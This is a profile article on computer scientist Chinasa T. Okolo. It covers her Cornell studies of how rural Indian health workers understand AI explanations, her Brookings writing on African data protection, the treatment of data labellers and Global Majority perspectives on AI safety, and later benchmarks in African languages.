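# Chinasa T. Okolo: from computer science at Cornell to AI policy at Brookings, Technecultura and the United Nations

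## Education, career and recognition

Chinasa T. Okolo is a Nigerian-American computer scientist who studies how people in lower-income countries use artificial intelligence and how their governments might regulate it. She founded Technecultura, a research institute, and works at the United Nations as a policy specialist on AI and emerging technologies. Before that she was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. She first became known for her doctoral research at Cornell University, in which she asked community health workers in rural India (usually local women with brief medical training who provide basic care) what they thought of AI. Her reputation grew as she helped draft AI strategies for the African Union and Nigeria, and in September 2024 TIME magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

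Four terms recur in Okolo's work. The Global South means the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Global Majority, the name she mostly uses in her later writing, covers the same regions and emphasizes that most of the world's people live there. AI governance is the set of laws, strategies, standards and institutions that guide how people develop and use AI. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems reliable and in line with human values, and to prevent them from causing serious harm.

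### From cell images to eye-tracking

Okolo grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, the daughter of Nigerian immigrants. She writes on her website that she left school with both a diploma and an associate's degree through an early-college programme that the city's public schools ran on a community-college campus. Her parents wanted her to become a medical doctor. In a September 2024 interview with Arukaino Umukoro, *How Infrastructure, Education can Boost Africa’s Adoption of AI, Development*, she said she had little wish to be a physician but a lasting interest in improving medicine, and that this interest led to her early research.

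Okolo entered Pomona College in Claremont, California, in 2014 and earned a Bachelor of Arts in computer science in 2018. In a CV from early 2025, she lists six research placements between her first year and the summer she graduated. Five dealt with biology or the brain, and the other was an eye-tracking project.

| When | Where | What she worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | University of Georgia | Computational methods for detecting changes in the shape of lung cells |
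| September 2015 to December 2016 | Pomona College, neuroscience | Code to track the movement of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and tests of its behaviour |
| Summer 2016 | Columbia University | Experiments on visual perception and decision-making in humans and other primates, using eye movements and response times |
| Summer 2017 | Carnegie Mellon University | The user interface of CellOrganizer, software that learns how cells are organised and generates images of them |
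| September 2017 to May 2018 | Pomona College, computer science | Sources of error in an eye-tracking system for web applications |
| Summer 2018 | Microsoft Research, Cambridge, UK | Computational models of quorum sensing, the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to their own numbers |

Okolo's summer work at Carnegie Mellon was still in computational biology. She had mostly written scientific code until then, but here she improved the interface and input-checking tools of software that biologists used to manage large sets of imaging files. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Chinasa T. Okolo’s CMU Experience Shaped Work in Equitable AI*, she recalled the project as one of her first chances to "understand human-computer interaction", the study of how people use computers. Robert Murphy, her supervisor there, later wrote one of her recommendation letters for graduate school.

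For her final-year project at Pomona, Okolo set out to find what made an eye-tracking system inaccurate. Alexandra Papoutsaki, a newly arrived professor, had built the system during her doctorate. The software had to find a person's face before it could follow their eyes, and it struggled to keep track of Okolo's face unless she sat in direct light. At the time, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini was publishing evidence that commercial facial recognition performed worst on women with darker skin. Okolo told a Pomona College podcast in November 2023 that this research and her own trouble with the tracker shaped the rest of the project and her path into AI.

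One student's test of one program under changing light does not measure bias, and Okolo has not claimed that it does, but the story fits what others remember about why she changed direction. In Pomona College's *TIME Magazine Names Chinasa T. Okolo ’18 One of 100 Most Influential*, Papoutsaki recalled a methodical student who was particularly interested in how some technologies exclude people of colour. The change was also less abrupt than the anecdote suggests. Okolo spent the summer after graduation modelling bacteria in Cambridge, and she carried her interest in medicine from biology into her next field. She told Umukoro that towards the end of college she saw AI entering daily life and wanted to know what it could do for health care, and what problems it might bring in countries unlike the United States, Germany or Canada.

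### Cornell and the approach to policy

Okolo began graduate study in computer science at Cornell in 2018. She spent her first year as a teaching assistant and became a research assistant in January 2019. According to Purdue University's *Chinasa T. Okolo*, she received her master's degree in 2021. She received her doctorate in 2023 with a dissertation titled *AI Explainability in the Global South*. Explainable AI methods show people why a model gave a particular output.

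Before Okolo began her research in India, the advisers she mainly worked with had run projects there and in several African countries. They had trained at the University of Washington, in a laboratory devoted to information technology for developing countries. One of them was Indian, which helped because Okolo does not speak Hindi. She told Pomona College that companies, charities and the Indian government were already aiming AI applications at community health workers, while researchers knew little about how those workers understood the technology. Her team found that the workers knew little about AI and held many misconceptions about it. This worried her because a health worker who cannot see why an application has reached a diagnosis would struggle to overrule it when it is wrong.

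In the podcast, recorded within months of her doctorate, she acknowledged that explainability can look like a "band-aid" for models whose workings nobody can understand. She was more excited about interpretability, which tries to make the models themselves understandable, and about machine learning models small enough to run on a phone, because a health worker in a village with a weak signal cannot rely on a remote server.

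From May to August 2021, Okolo interned remotely in a health group at Apple, where she developed responsible AI methods for health sensing. She was applying the same concern for responsible AI to rural clinics at the time. Her curriculum vitae describes the internship in one line, so it is hard to judge what came of it.

Her policy work began well before she left Cornell. In June 2022 she became a drafting member for the African Union's continental AI strategy and joined the US technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. For the second half of that year she tracked investment in African start-ups for Harambeans, a network of African entrepreneurs. Early in 2023 she spent two months researching African technology regulation for a submission to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital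 cooperation. In March she joined a standards group on algorithmic bias.

Okolo seems to have expected a university career. According to a Purdue University profile written shortly before she finished her doctorate, she planned to teach courses in human-centred computing "as a professor", with students from several disciplines. She joined Brookings in August 2023. She explained in the Pomona College podcast that her research had kept leading her to questions of governance, especially in emerging markets, and that her African Union work had persuaded her to build a career around them.

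### Brookings and after

Okolo was a fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, where she wrote mainly about AI policy in Africa and other emerging markets. While there, she also worked as an expert consultant to Nigeria's communications ministry from December 2023 to August 2024. She helped develop the national AI strategy and assessed research grant applications.

In the podcast, during her first months there, she called it a misconception that AI could take over the world. She argued that people have control because they collect the data, train the models and choose where to deploy them, and that AI "will never take control on its own". People do all of these things, but her conclusion does not follow, because engineers can take part in every stage of building a system and still fail to control what it does afterwards. Three months later, in February 2024, she began contributing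 to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the risks of advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

She left Brookings in 2025, probably around the middle of the year. Her curriculum vitae, which has entries up to January 2025, lists the fellowship as current. So did the speaker biography in Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* that April, although conference organisers often reuse old biographies. By September 2025, Brookings' *Chinasa T. Okolo* stated that she "was a fellow".

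Okolo founded Technecultura before she left Brookings. *Chinasa T. Okolo*, a biography from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), lists her as both the institute's founder and scientific director and a Brookings fellow. She then took a post at the United Nations. She gives her title there as AI and Emerging Technologies Policy Specialist, while she is listed in Lawfare's *Chinasa T. Okolo* as "AI policy advisor". According to the dates in Okolo's *Awards & Honors*, two fellowships overlapped with these roles. One, on technology in the public interest, began in October 2025 with The OpEd Project and the MacArthur Foundation, and the other began in January 2026 in the World Bank's development economics research group.

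In the 2023 podcast, Okolo talked about one day founding "my own thing", with more grassroots work, and about living in Africa, perhaps in Nigeria or South Africa. She has since founded the institute, but as of June 2026 her website still listed her as based in Washington.

### Awards and the TIME profile

Okolo received her first notable honour outside the university in December 2021, when she was named on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics. Stanford University chose her for its Rising Stars programme in management science and engineering in May 2023, and Purdue chose her for its Trailblazers in Engineering programme in July. TIME recognised her on 5 September 2024. In December 2024 Forbes included her in its first 30 Under 30 list devoted to AI. Okolo writes in *Awards and Honors* that *New African* magazine also named her among the year's most influential Africans that month.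 In 2025 she appeared on lists by AfroTech, Black Professionals in International Affairs and TechCabal, which covers African technology.

Lists of this kind measure visibility better than effect. In 2024, according to Pomona College, Okolo was invited to speak in six countries on four continents, including Brazil, Belgium and Senegal, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* quoted her. Citations in government reports are better evidence that policymakers read her work. Her website lists two: a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives cited her research in its 2024 report on AI, and a 2025 report written for Congress on ways of regulating the technology also cited it.

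In *Chinasa T. Okolo*, TIME correspondent Andrew R. Chow (2024) justified including her more by her policy work than by her research in India. He wrote that communities in the Global South risk missing out on AI, suffering from biased systems or losing control of their data, and credited Okolo with trying to reduce those risks through advocacy, public speaking and research. He named three documents to which she had contributed passages: the African Union's AI strategy, Nigeria's national AI strategy, and the AI safety report led by Bengio. All three had many contributors, and Chow did not identify which passages were hers, so the profile establishes that she took part but not how much she influenced the documents.

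On 7 November 2026, XOL Africa's *Nigerian-American AI researcher Chinasa Okolo named among TIME’s most influential people* (2026) reported the TIME honour as if it were new and tied it to a celebration by the U.S. Mission in Nigeria. The article most likely concerns her September 2024 listing, the only one that TIME's own pages establish. Okolo is not among the leaders or innovators in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) or in the 2026 list, which TIME (2026) had published ten weeks before the article. Her own record of awards, which runs to December 2025, lists the TIME honour once, under September 2024.

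In the TIME profile, Okolo said she hoped AI would contribute to the social and economic development Africa has needed for half a century. Chow listed the detection of floods and crop diseases among the possible benefits. Okolo also worried that competition over AI would reduce African countries' autonomy and "perpetuate neo-colonial practices" that had already damaged their economies. Harm can also come from local sources, and Chow gave the example of digital harassment on microlending platforms, which make very small loans.

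Later that month she told Umukoro how the hope might come true, and was more cautious than in the quotation in TIME. She thought adopting AI in African health care, farming or schools was "a bit early", because a hospital tool is of little use without hospitals or staff to operate it. But she expected the enthusiasm to have a "ricochet effect", in which governments that wanted AI would first have to attend to electricity, telecommunications and education. That depends on politics as much as technology, since a government could just as well buy the software and not build the clinic, and Okolo gave no example of the effect having already occurred. Nigeria had just announced a fund of 100 million naira, about $61,000, for young AI start-ups, which she called a good start but "relatively paltry" by the standards of start-up funding elsewhere.

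## What health workers in rural India made of AI

In her doctoral research, Okolo studied whether people new to AI can understand the tools that companies and governments give them, and judge when to rely on those tools. She studied this among India's community health workers, who often make serious decisions with no doctor nearby.

India has about a million of these workers, called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists). After a few weeks of training, an ASHA goes door to door in her own village, advising families on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception and sending patients to a clinic when they need one. The government pays her by the task. An app that could diagnose a disease through a phone camera has obvious appeal in this job.

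Explainable AI for photographs usually marks the parts of the image that influenced the model's answer. A worker could then see, for example, that an app had based its answer on a shadow rather than the child. Okolo first studied what ASHAs believed about AI when nobody explained it, and then how they interpreted the explanations.

### Twenty-one telephone interviews

For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in western Uttar Pradesh by telephone between June and August 2020, when the pandemic ruled out visits. The women had 12 years' experience on average. None used a computer, four had only a basic phone, and ten of the 17 smartphone users had used one for a year or less.

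Half an hour before each call, the researchers sent a 2.5-minute video in Hindi over WhatsApp. An ASHA visits a mother with a sick baby and scans the baby with a phone app, which reports pneumonia. She gives antibiotics and tells the mother to expect a recovery within days. According to the script, the app sometimes makes mistakes. Because people often praise a new technology to please whoever is asking, the researchers made two versions. Eight women saw a mother who welcomed the app and 13 saw one who distrusted it. The two groups gave similar answers, though with so few people only a very large difference would have been detectable.

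All 21 health workers said they knew nothing about AI. Pressed to guess how the app worked, nine reasoned that the camera must detect signs such as fast breathing, and ten assumed that the app went through the symptoms as they did. These guesses were sensible, but some of the women also argued that if the app could recognise pneumonia, it could surely recognise other conditions, such as cancer, coronavirus and hunger. Okolo and colleagues called this a utopian view of AI.

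The women did not fear for their jobs, because an app cannot weigh a child, hand over medicine or take a family to the health centre, and someone has to carry the phone. The video may have encouraged this answer, since it showed an ASHA operating the app. But when the interviewers suggested that patients might use the app on their own, eight women objected that villagers would rather wait for the ASHA.

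Their answers about trust were harder to reconcile with one another:

| What the worker said | Number, of 21 |
|---|---|
| She would trust the app | 17 |
| She would believe the app over her own diagnosis if they conflicted | 6 |
| Patients would believe her over the app | 19 |
| Her own knowledge would tell her when the app was wrong | 15 |
| She might fail to notice a wrong diagnosis | 1 |
| She would not tell patients about a malfunction or a conflict | 3 |

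The researchers revised their questions after each interview, so these figures show how many women made each point. More might have agreed if asked directly.

The women who expected to recognise a mistake said they would run the app again until it gave the diagnosis they believed to be right. Repeating a measurement can help when a device occasionally errs, but only if the user will accept whatever result it gives. A worker who stops only when she gets the diagnosis she expects will get it whether or not it is right, so the app adds only false reassurance. Because the women rated the app so highly, Okolo and colleagues thought they were more likely to leave a wrong diagnosis unchallenged than to run the app again.

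The women considered phone numbers, addresses and national identity numbers sensitive, and one recalled a fraud in which ASHAs lost money after someone obtained theirs. They generally did not consider health information sensitive, least of all a baby's. Twelve shared their smartphones with their families, and one woman's husband read her messages and told her when any were about work. Some welcomed the government seeing the app's records because officials would learn how hard they worked. The researchers left open whether developers should impose Western rules of medical privacy on people who think differently about it.

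### What LIME and SHAP do

The telephone study had shown a need for explanations that beginners could follow. For *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (2022), Okolo, Dell and Vashistha searched the literature with 192 combinations of terms to find out who was working on such explanations. They found 208 papers, shortlisted 115 and kept 16, all from 2019 to 2021. Thirteen of the 16 applied a technical explanation method. Only three, including the team's own telephone study, involved the intended users, and only one attempted to put a system into use. Six papers concerned India and one focused on Africa. The search covered only papers in English, so it probably missed some Latin American work. Language alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these 16 papers and the roughly 18,000 on explainable AI that Google Scholar listed for the same three years.

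Nearly all the technical papers used an algorithm such as LIME or SHAP, the two most popular methods for explaining a single prediction. Given a photograph, for example, LIME makes many copies with different patches blanked out and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a much simpler model that imitates the original model on images similar to that photograph. The simpler model shows which patches raised or lowered the output.

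SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features of the input. Suppose a model looks at only two parts of a baby, the chest and the feet. Revealing the feet raises the model's score for severe jaundice by 20 points when the chest is hidden and by 30 points when the chest is visible. SHAP credits the feet with the average, 25 points. With more features, SHAP averages over many more combinations.

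Both methods describe the model directly and the patient only indirectly. If a model had learned to react to the colour of the blanket, a correct explanation would highlight the blanket.

### A session with the yellow doll

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried simplified versions of LIME and SHAP with 35 ASHAs in rural Uttar Pradesh, this time in person. They chose jaundice in newborns, in which a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the blood and turns the skin yellow. How far the yellowness has spread down from the head is a rough guide to severity, and in severe cases it reaches the palms and soles.

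Each session took place in a closed room at a community health centre. The researchers asked the worker about her phone use and how she recognised jaundice, then demonstrated the app on an iPad. The app was a mock-up made in design software, with no model behind it, and the team had chosen its result before the session. They gave her a life-size baby doll they had coloured yellow. She photographed it, and the app reported jaundice and its severity. The researchers asked how she thought the app had reached its answer. She then opened the first explanation, said aloud what she took it to mean, and did the same with the second. Finally, she said which she preferred and whether she would want such explanations in a real app.

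The LIME screen showed her photograph beside a copy with the influential areas shaded. These were the hands and feet for severe jaundice, or the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for moderate jaundice. The SHAP screen had three copies, labelled mild, moderate and severe, with small coloured squares marking areas that counted for or against each label. LIME and SHAP normally use red, but staff at the partner organisation warned that red means danger in public health messages, so the team used yellow for areas that counted in favour of a prediction.

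Most workers thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice. One took the yellow squares as infected and the green ones as healthy. The workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body and said so when they discussed the disease by itself, but when looking at the picture, they said some parts had more of it than others.

Yellow was an unfortunate colour for marking important areas on a baby with jaundice. The marked areas were also easy to mistake for symptoms because the areas that counted towards "severe" were the ones where severe jaundice shows. Important areas and symptoms differ only in cases such as a foot that is not yellow, which is not a symptom but helps a model classify the jaundice as moderate rather than severe.

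The team changed the design as the study went on. When they used pink, workers took the darker shade to mean worse jaundice. Replacing colour with outlines, shapes and written labels helped a few workers understand that the marked areas had informed the computer's answer, but most still took the marks for symptoms.

Numbers and layout caused more misunderstandings. Only one of the 35 health workers could use the colour scale beside the images. Another took "95% confidence" for a body temperature in Fahrenheit. Several thought the row of SHAP images showed the course of an illness, and in one version the baby improved with medicine and then relapsed. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophesied", which led one woman to conclude that the result was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. The researchers had hoped for roughly this kind of caution.

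Most of the others were less cautious. They compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one insisted that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves.

Even so, the workers strongly favoured keeping the explanations. They hoped to learn from them how to recognise jaundice, and to use them to show families why a baby needed a doctor, much as they already used printed pictures with pregnant women. But the woman whose remark gave the paper its title found both explanations confusing and told the researchers to remove them unless workers could understand them.

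The workers could be confused by the explanations and still enthusiastic about them because they wanted a teaching aid and a way to convince families, while LIME and SHAP mainly serve developers who want to inspect a model. A picture that convinces a family will also convince them when the diagnosis is wrong. Okolo and colleagues found that explanations reinforced the workers' already high trust, so the workers' wish to keep them is poor evidence that they would make the app safer.

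The researchers suggested short guided tutorials, and explanations that name the symptoms behind a prediction. They also proposed studying what ASHAs do when a rapid test is inconclusive and building similar steps into the app. They did not test these ideas in the study.

### How far the evidence reaches

Samples of 21 and 35 are reasonable for discovering what kinds of ideas people have, but they cannot show how common those ideas are among a million ASHAs, particularly when all the participants came from one state. Both studies also reached the workers through the same grassroots organisation, which runs health programmes in western Uttar Pradesh, and a member of its staff was present at the interviews in the second study. Workers who knew the organisation through their jobs may have hesitated to criticise the researchers' app. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm more than their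 confusion, which they had no obvious motive to fake.

A more serious limitation is that neither study used a working model. The app in the video was right, and the mock app reported jaundice in a doll that was plainly yellow. Neither study tested whether workers would follow a wrong diagnosis, so the case for overreliance is based on what workers said. The jaundice study also did not compare workers who saw explanations with workers who saw none. Okolo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the problem was their drawings, the complexity of the medical information, or LIME and SHAP.

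### The people who build the tools

In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023), Okolo argued that an AI system's explanations have to suit the culture of the people receiving them. She borrowed the idea of intercultural ethics, in which people from different cultures negotiate the norms for dealing with one another. She asked researchers to design explanations together with users, study local ideas of privacy, fairness and trust, address the power imbalance between themselves and the communities they work in, and test the results in real settings. The paper contains no experiment, and Okolo presented the approach as only part of a solution, adding that some problems do not call for AI at all. Few designers would object to her advice in principle, but they may not have the time and skills to follow it.

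For *Explainable AI in Practice* (2024), Okolo and Lin interviewed 12 people in May and June 2023 who built AI for social purposes in the Global South, such as detecting cassava disease or predicting poaching. All 12 thought explainable AI would help their own work, but only three used it. The others lacked the expertise, could not easily fit the methods into their projects or had different priorities. Three admitted they did not know exactly how their own algorithms worked. Some also doubted explanations would help the eventual users, and one pointed out that even people with engineering backgrounds struggle to understand the models. Twelve volunteers are too few to generalize from with confidence, but people who agree to an interview on this subject are probably more interested in explanations than their colleagues, so actual use may be even lower.

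### From diagnostic apps to chatbots

Later researchers have mostly given ASHAs chatbots built on large language models, which answer in ordinary sentences. The worker no longer has to decode a coloured picture, but she still has to judge how far to believe the chatbot's answers.

In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) studied a WhatsApp chatbot over two months with 20 ASHAs and 15 of their supervisors in Rajasthan. The team included Aditya Vashistha, Okolo's co-author on both of her ASHA studies, and drew on her recommendation of training and continuing technical support. The chatbot used GPT-4 to answer questions from approved health documents. If they held no answer, it sent the question to several supervisors and returned the answer most of them agreed on.

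In a pilot, test users asked 374 questions. They judged 273 replies accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and nine wrong. The chatbot replied to the other 75 questions that it did not know. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the official documents, which an ASHA could hardly have detected. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

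The ASHAs liked that they could ask basic or embarrassing questions in private. They came to treat the chatbot as an authority, partly because it told them when it had no answer. Their trust had a better basis than trust in an imaginary pneumonia app, but it would not help them spot the occasional wrong reply. Ramjee and colleagues also mention a tool that reduced ASHAs' overreliance more directly, by letting them compare what they expected an AI system to do with what it did.

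*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) examined whether ASHAs responded differently when a chatbot gave advice as a peer, through a story or as an authority. According to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), the workers preferred stories to plain information, but stories also led them to accept advice uncritically when the case was ambiguous. Designing a chatbot around users' preferences could therefore make them less critical of its advice.

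In September 2026 Sehgal and colleagues published their own study of how ASHAs talk to the women they advise. They visited 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan. At the start of each session, a member of a partner organisation handed the ASHA a phone and said that a woman needed guidance. The caller was an actor with scripted worries about contraception or sterilisation, and the researchers explained this and asked for consent only afterwards. Most often the ASHAs did not engage with the caller's worry and instead returned to health risks, denied that there was a problem, promised unspecified help or listed contraceptives with little explanation.

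One ASHA told the caller twice that becoming pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home would do no harm. Interviewed afterwards, she correctly described the risks. A short call from a stranger is an artificial test, and several participants seemed to think the government was evaluating them. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about interview evidence, including Okolo's, because a worker who says she would recognise a wrong diagnosis may not do so during a visit.

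The ASHAs also tried rehearsing such conversations with a chatbot that played a reluctant client. Several suggested other uses, such as asking it medical questions or playing its voice to a woman's relatives. The women in Okolo's telephone study had similarly hoped that an app would make families take their diagnoses more seriously. Relying on technology to persuade families is riskier with contraception, because India has a history of coercive population control and ASHAs receive a payment for each sterilisation client. Sehgal and colleagues count an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome, and recommend keeping the chatbot as a rehearsal tool for ASHAs.

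## Brookings: African AI policy and a wider idea of AI safety

In India, Okolo had studied whether a health worker could understand an app. At Brookings, from August 2023, she wrote about what countries need before they can benefit much from AI, and later about who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

At first she wrote largely about basic services. In *AI in the Global South* (2023), Okolo listed promising projects, such as detecting diseased cassava in East Africa and identifying at-risk students in Colombia. But only 36% of Africans were online in 2021, and only 30.4% of people in rural sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, compared with 98.3% in rural South Asia. She also cited a PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which the Global South outside China would get $1.7 trillion, or about 11%.

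Okolo wanted governments to train researchers, teach digital skills in schools and invest in cloud computing that did not depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft. She also wanted richer countries to give the Global South seats in international talks on AI. She warned against treating AI as a "panacea" and asked governments to keep building up ordinary social services. She did not say which of these should come first if a government could afford only one.

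### Why data protection comes first

In Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024), Okolo counted seven African countries with national AI strategies and none with an AI law. About 36 of the continent's 54 countries had data protection laws, which limit what companies and officials may do with personal information. She proposed starting AI regulation from those laws.

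Developers build AI from data, much of it about people, so a regulator who controls how companies collect and share data already controls part of how they make AI. Amending a law is also easier than writing a new one, and nearly every African country has a digital ministry that could do this. Okolo wanted the amended laws to cover problems that large language models had made more pressing, including data quality and the treatment of the workers who label data. In *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (2024), she added the illegal scraping of data to train AI to these problems.

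None of this helps if companies can ignore the law. In the Brookings podcast interview *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa* (2024), Okolo called the existing laws "quite robust" but said she saw little enforcement given the scale of bad practice. She named Kenya as a country that did pursue offenders, and cited the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as a law with real enforcement. She said that AI laws would take a while and that better data laws would protect people in the meantime. A government that cannot enforce its privacy law is also unlikely to enforce an AI law, which is harder to apply.

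Okolo did not blame governments for being slow, because few officials know the subject well and she thought schools and health care should come before AI. But she insisted that a strategy could not replace regulation.

The European precedent is weaker than Okolo suggests. She treats the GDPR as the foundation of the EU's AI Act, which did come later, but the Act takes much of its structure from product safety law. Data protection law also doesn't address some harms. In *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (2024), Asiegbu and Okolo described a fake recording that spread during Nigeria's 2023 elections, in which opposition leaders appeared to plot to compromise the vote. A privacy regulator can do little about an anonymous forgery on WhatsApp. They also worried about African governments buying digital surveillance tools, and a ministry is badly placed to police its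 own government's purchases. Data protection is a sensible first law, but it needs a regulator independent of the ministries Okolo wanted to lead the reform.

### "The only way" in Kigali

In April 2025 Okolo attended the first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Rwanda, along with almost 2,000 delegates. At the summit, 49 of the African Union's 55 member states signed a declaration on AI. She welcomed it as the continent's first joint agreement on the subject, but she was worried by what she heard in the sessions.

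A report distributed at one session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University claimed that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. In *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025), Okolo used the report as her main example of technosolutionism, the belief that technology can by itself solve social and political problems. She pointed out that technology companies have products to sell, and that African governments are probably their largest potential customers on the continent. This commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, not proof that it is false, but "only" is hard to defend for sectors that also lack electricity and trained staff.

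Okolo preferred methods that suit weak networks and cheap devices, such as shrinking a model so that it runs on a phone, or training a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. She still thought the enthusiasm might improve basic services somewhat, as she had told Umukoro the year before.

Okolo rightly rejected another speaker's predicted date of the end of 2025 for artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most mental tasks. Her own view that AI was "quite far" from general intelligence has also dated, since models have improved greatly in mathematics and software since August 2025. Her better objection was that a system that works badly in most of the world's languages arguably isn't general.

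### The people who label the data

Many AI models learn from examples that people have labelled, and companies often send this work to poorer countries through contractors. In *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (2024), Okolo and Tano cited reporting that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour to label graphic text for ChatGPT's content filter, reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Okolo and Tano also objected that clients make labellers use American categories, such as those for race, that do not fit the places where the labellers live.

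In *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (2025), Du and Okolo gathered more evidence. Oxford's Fairwork project had surveyed over 700 workers and found that none of 15 digital labour platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, contracts and conditions. The labour rights group Equidem had interviewed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress. These interviews show that such harm occurs, though the sample is too small to show how common it is.

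Du and Okolo, citing the World Bank, put the number of data workers at 150 to 430 million. The Bank's 2023 report gave almost exactly that range for all online gig workers, including translators and programmers, so the number of data workers must be lower.

Du and Okolo blamed subcontracting for many of the workers' problems. A worker who does not know whose system she is training cannot complain to the company behind it. Some Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms. Courts have begun to help, and one in Kenya ruled that dismissed content moderators could sue a platform. But Du and Okolo thought separate lawsuits would never fix the whole industry. They asked regional bodies such as the African Union for binding rules, and governments for mental health support, paid leave and protection for collective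 bargaining. They also wanted companies to tell workers what a task involves and let them move away from disturbing material.

Okolo and Tano had gone further and asked American companies to follow American labour standards abroad, including on wages. This could eliminate the jobs along with the abuse, because low wages are a main reason for outsourcing. Okolo and Tano acknowledged that many African economies offer too little other work. The rules on information, counselling and reassignment cost less and are less likely to lead to job losses. Automation may remove some of the jobs anyway. Du and Okolo accepted that software could spare people the worst images, for instance by blurring them, but cited a leaked Facebook document according to which the company's algorithms wrongly removed or flagged nonviolent Arabic content as terrorist 77% of the time.

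### Whose idea of safety

In February 2025 Okolo brought these concerns into the debate on AI safety with a series of essays she organised for Brookings. In her introduction, *A new writing series* (2025), she argued that the field mainly serves institutions in rich countries and often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that people already suffer. The series had six contributors and covered five regions. Five of the contributors joined Okolo for an online event on 19 February.

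| Region | Contributors | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Grace Chege | Openly shared models help African safety researchers, but foreign developers decide what to share |
| Southeast Asia | Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon | Western governments should work with the region on risks such as AI-assisted cybercrime |
| Latin America | Maia Levy Daniel | Bills and strategies mention safety but seldom tell companies what to do |
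| Caribbean | Craig Ramlal | Small states need control of their data and AI that runs on little computing power |
| Oceania | Ben Kereopa-Yorke | Safety should begin with the water, energy and culture that AI already takes from communities |

Okolo acknowledged that the series left out the Middle East, South Asia and Central Asia. She also noted that AI harms marginalised groups in rich countries.

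She had two complaints about the international AI safety summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Critics had found the choice of participants opaque and the range of countries too narrow, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley declaration. The governments present had also promised to help poorer countries develop AI, but there was no clear way to check whether the money arrived. Her second complaint is stronger, because signing the declaration gives a country little influence if nobody tracks the promises.

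Okolo argued that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, test American knowledge as if it were general knowledge. She named MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both are in English and rely on American law, history and culture. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can correctly answer a question about Nigerian law in Hausa.

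Okolo made five recommendations. She asked governments, companies and research organisations to study where AI fails in Global Majority countries by observing and working with the people who use it, as she had done in India. She asked for benchmarks that reflect local knowledge, and for new safety frameworks that draw on more than Western thought. She wanted funders and technology companies to help local researchers build their own datasets and models. She also wanted the debate to move beyond exclusive summits, and governments to publish measures of who takes part. The request for new frameworks is the vaguest, because she did not describe one or explain what it would forbid that current frameworks allow.

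Her contributors disagreed about how much computing infrastructure a country needs to own. In the transcript of the Brookings event *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own data centres, because chips improve so fast that a centre may be out of date when it opens. Ramlal replied that most governments would refuse to let another country process sensitive national data. Kraprayoon suggested separating the uses that affect national security and negotiating access to foreign computing for the rest, which seems more realistic for a small state.

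### From the bar exam to the school certificate

Okolo's benchmark proposal is the easiest to test. She criticized developers for treating the US bar exam for lawyers as a standard measure of a model's ability, and suggested adding exams such as the West African Senior School Certificate Examination, which students take at the end of secondary school.

Aremu, Alabi and colleagues had already tried part of this for *NaijaRC* (2023), collecting past reading-comprehension questions from the certificate's Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá papers. They could find only printed copies, so they scanned them and corrected the accents by hand. One Yorùbá passage is about a cocoa farmer whose son goes to school in one town, attends university in another and takes a further law degree abroad. The question asks for the farmer's home town, and the wrong answers are the three places where the son studied. Answering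 it requires only the ability to follow a simple story in Yorùbá.

GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, answered 48.9% of the Hausa questions correctly, 40.9% of the Igbo and 33.0% of the Yorùbá. Each question had four choices, so guessing would get about 25%. With only 171 Yorùbá questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the model did barely better than chance in Yorùbá, which no one could have predicted from a bar exam score.

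Many more tests in African languages have appeared since. *Where Are We?* (2025) includes two that each cover 15 languages, one on general knowledge and one on school mathematics. AfroBench, a larger collection, covers 64 languages and 15 kinds of task, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). Many of these tests use translated questions, although Okolo had asked for more than translation.

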